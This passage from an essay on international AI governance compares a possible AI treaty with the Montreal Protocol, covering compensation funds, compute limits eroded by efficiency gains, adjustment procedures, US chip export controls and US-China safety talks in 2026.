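The Multilateral Fund could calculate the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory because the conversion required new equipment. Some costs of an AI treaty, such as hiring extra inspectors for data centres, would be just as easy to count. The monitoring service proposed by Trager and colleagues would reduce these costs, though they do not say who would pay for it.

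The larger cost is the value of AI that a country agrees not to build. A reviewer would have to estimate the profits a company would have made from a model that doesn't exist, even though the company might have failed. Any government could also claim that it had been about to build such a model. The ozone fund had a milder version of this problem with factories that might have closed anyway.

Developing countries want money for AI mainly so that they can get more AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report from an organisation based in China, lists a UN resolution on building countries' AI capacity and a report by the UN Secretary-General on ways to finance it. A fund could offer computing time, training and access to safe models to countries that accept the limits. This would be more like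 supplying CFC substitutes than paying for lost sales, and donors could track what they gave.

Payments would do little to bring the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, into an AI treaty, because nobody could pay either one enough to give up a lead in AI. In 1990, by contrast, donors to the Montreal Protocol could offer China and India sums that were small for the donors and useful to the recipients.

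### Limits that must tighten to stand still

Because training gets more efficient, a fixed limit on training computation grows weaker each year, as if each tonne of CFC-11 destroyed three times as much ozone as a tonne released the year before. An AI treaty would therefore need something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure far more than the Protocol itself did.

The ozone procedure would be too slow, because an adjustment normally takes effect at least a year after it is proposed. On the trend above, the training that the new limit was meant to stop would need only a third as many calculations a year later.

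The draft treaty lets the head of the agency change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council has 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes. Ten of its 15 members form a quorum, so six votes could tighten the limit for every party, including the United States and China. It seems unlikely that either would accept this, given that the parties to the Montreal Protocol have never adjusted a limit by vote.

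A council of only the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would remove that objection but leave every other country without a say. In MIRI's *Summary* of their agreement, a technical body updates the limits. Other governments might accept its advice as they accepted the ozone panels' advice, but only if they trusted the two countries supervising it.

The experts would also need good information. The ozone panels could recruit specialists from industry and publish their findings, but Trager and colleagues warn that setting a limit on AI training may require knowledge of developers' newest methods, which companies and governments want to keep secret. As a partial solution, they suggest that a regulator could use a model's test scores and the number of calculations used to train it to estimate the gain in efficiency, without learning how the developer achieved that gain.

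Governments could instead base the limits on what a model can do. The Indian Express recommends internationally agreed capability thresholds that would trigger tests before a model's release. Such thresholds would not weaken as training became more efficient. But nobody can test a model before training it, and a test may miss a dangerous ability. A sensible treaty might both limit the calculations used in training and require tests afterwards.

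Tightening limits on AI would also get harder over time. In the 1990s, the parties to the ozone treaty usually tightened their limits after substitutes had become available or cheaper. Each new cut in the AI limit would make governments and companies give up more of the AI they could otherwise have, unless safety research produced a way to build it safely.

### American chip controls are not a nonparty clause

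The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the rules several times. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. China did not have to accept any limits on AI in return.

Under the ozone treaty, any country could escape the trade ban by joining or by showing that it met the limits, and the countries that imposed the ban had accepted the same limits. The American controls differ from this nonparty clause because their purpose is to preserve an American advantage, so China cannot end them by regulating AI well. They may slow China down, but they give it no reason to join an agreement.

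Even the plan by Trager and colleagues blurs this distinction. They say certification would probably be necessary for receiving AI chips but not sufficient, because existing export controls also depend on other considerations. China could therefore meet every standard and still not get the chips. A government that expected this would have much less reason to seek certification.

The World Internet Conference criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate, and claims that they have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. It calls for a system centred on the UN, and its report reflects Chinese views, but its point about cooperation is sound. An American official could reply that the controls give Washington something to offer. If the United States promised to lift them for any country that accepted verified limits, they would be much more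 like Article 4. That offer would be worth less if China learned to make equally good chips first.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, are not on the list. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups. The declaration could help enforce a future chip ban, but as VOA describes it, it sets no limits on AI for anyone.

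### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are discussing AI safety, but not limits on what companies may build. At a September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. VOA reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet working. The leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials hoped to agree there on ways to share safety warnings and methods of testing advanced systems.

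The Tribune compares the channel with the Cold War hotline and points out that in 1963 both sides knew what a nuclear incident was. There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. A shared definition would also be useful for a later treaty, just as the ozone parties had to agree on how to count the chemicals before they could set limits.

Neither the US nor China seems ready for anything stronger. At the UN Security Council, Trump's science adviser rejected centralised international control of AI, and the White House then announced a voluntary accord with American companies. Xi has said that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but The Tribune notes that China has made no concessions on capability. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing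 AI.

In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing and outside review of frontier models. They also asked the UN to consider creating a body that could set standards and check compliance. The United States, China and India did not sign. The two leading AI powers are holding back, unlike the largest user of CFCs, which pushed for strict limits in the ozone negotiations.

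Supporters of a treaty can reply that the ozone agreements also began with a convention that set no limits. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

The UN's work on cybersecurity is a less encouraging precedent. According to The Indian Express, government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. In 2017 the talks deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war. The UN now has a permanent forum, but the norms are still not binding.
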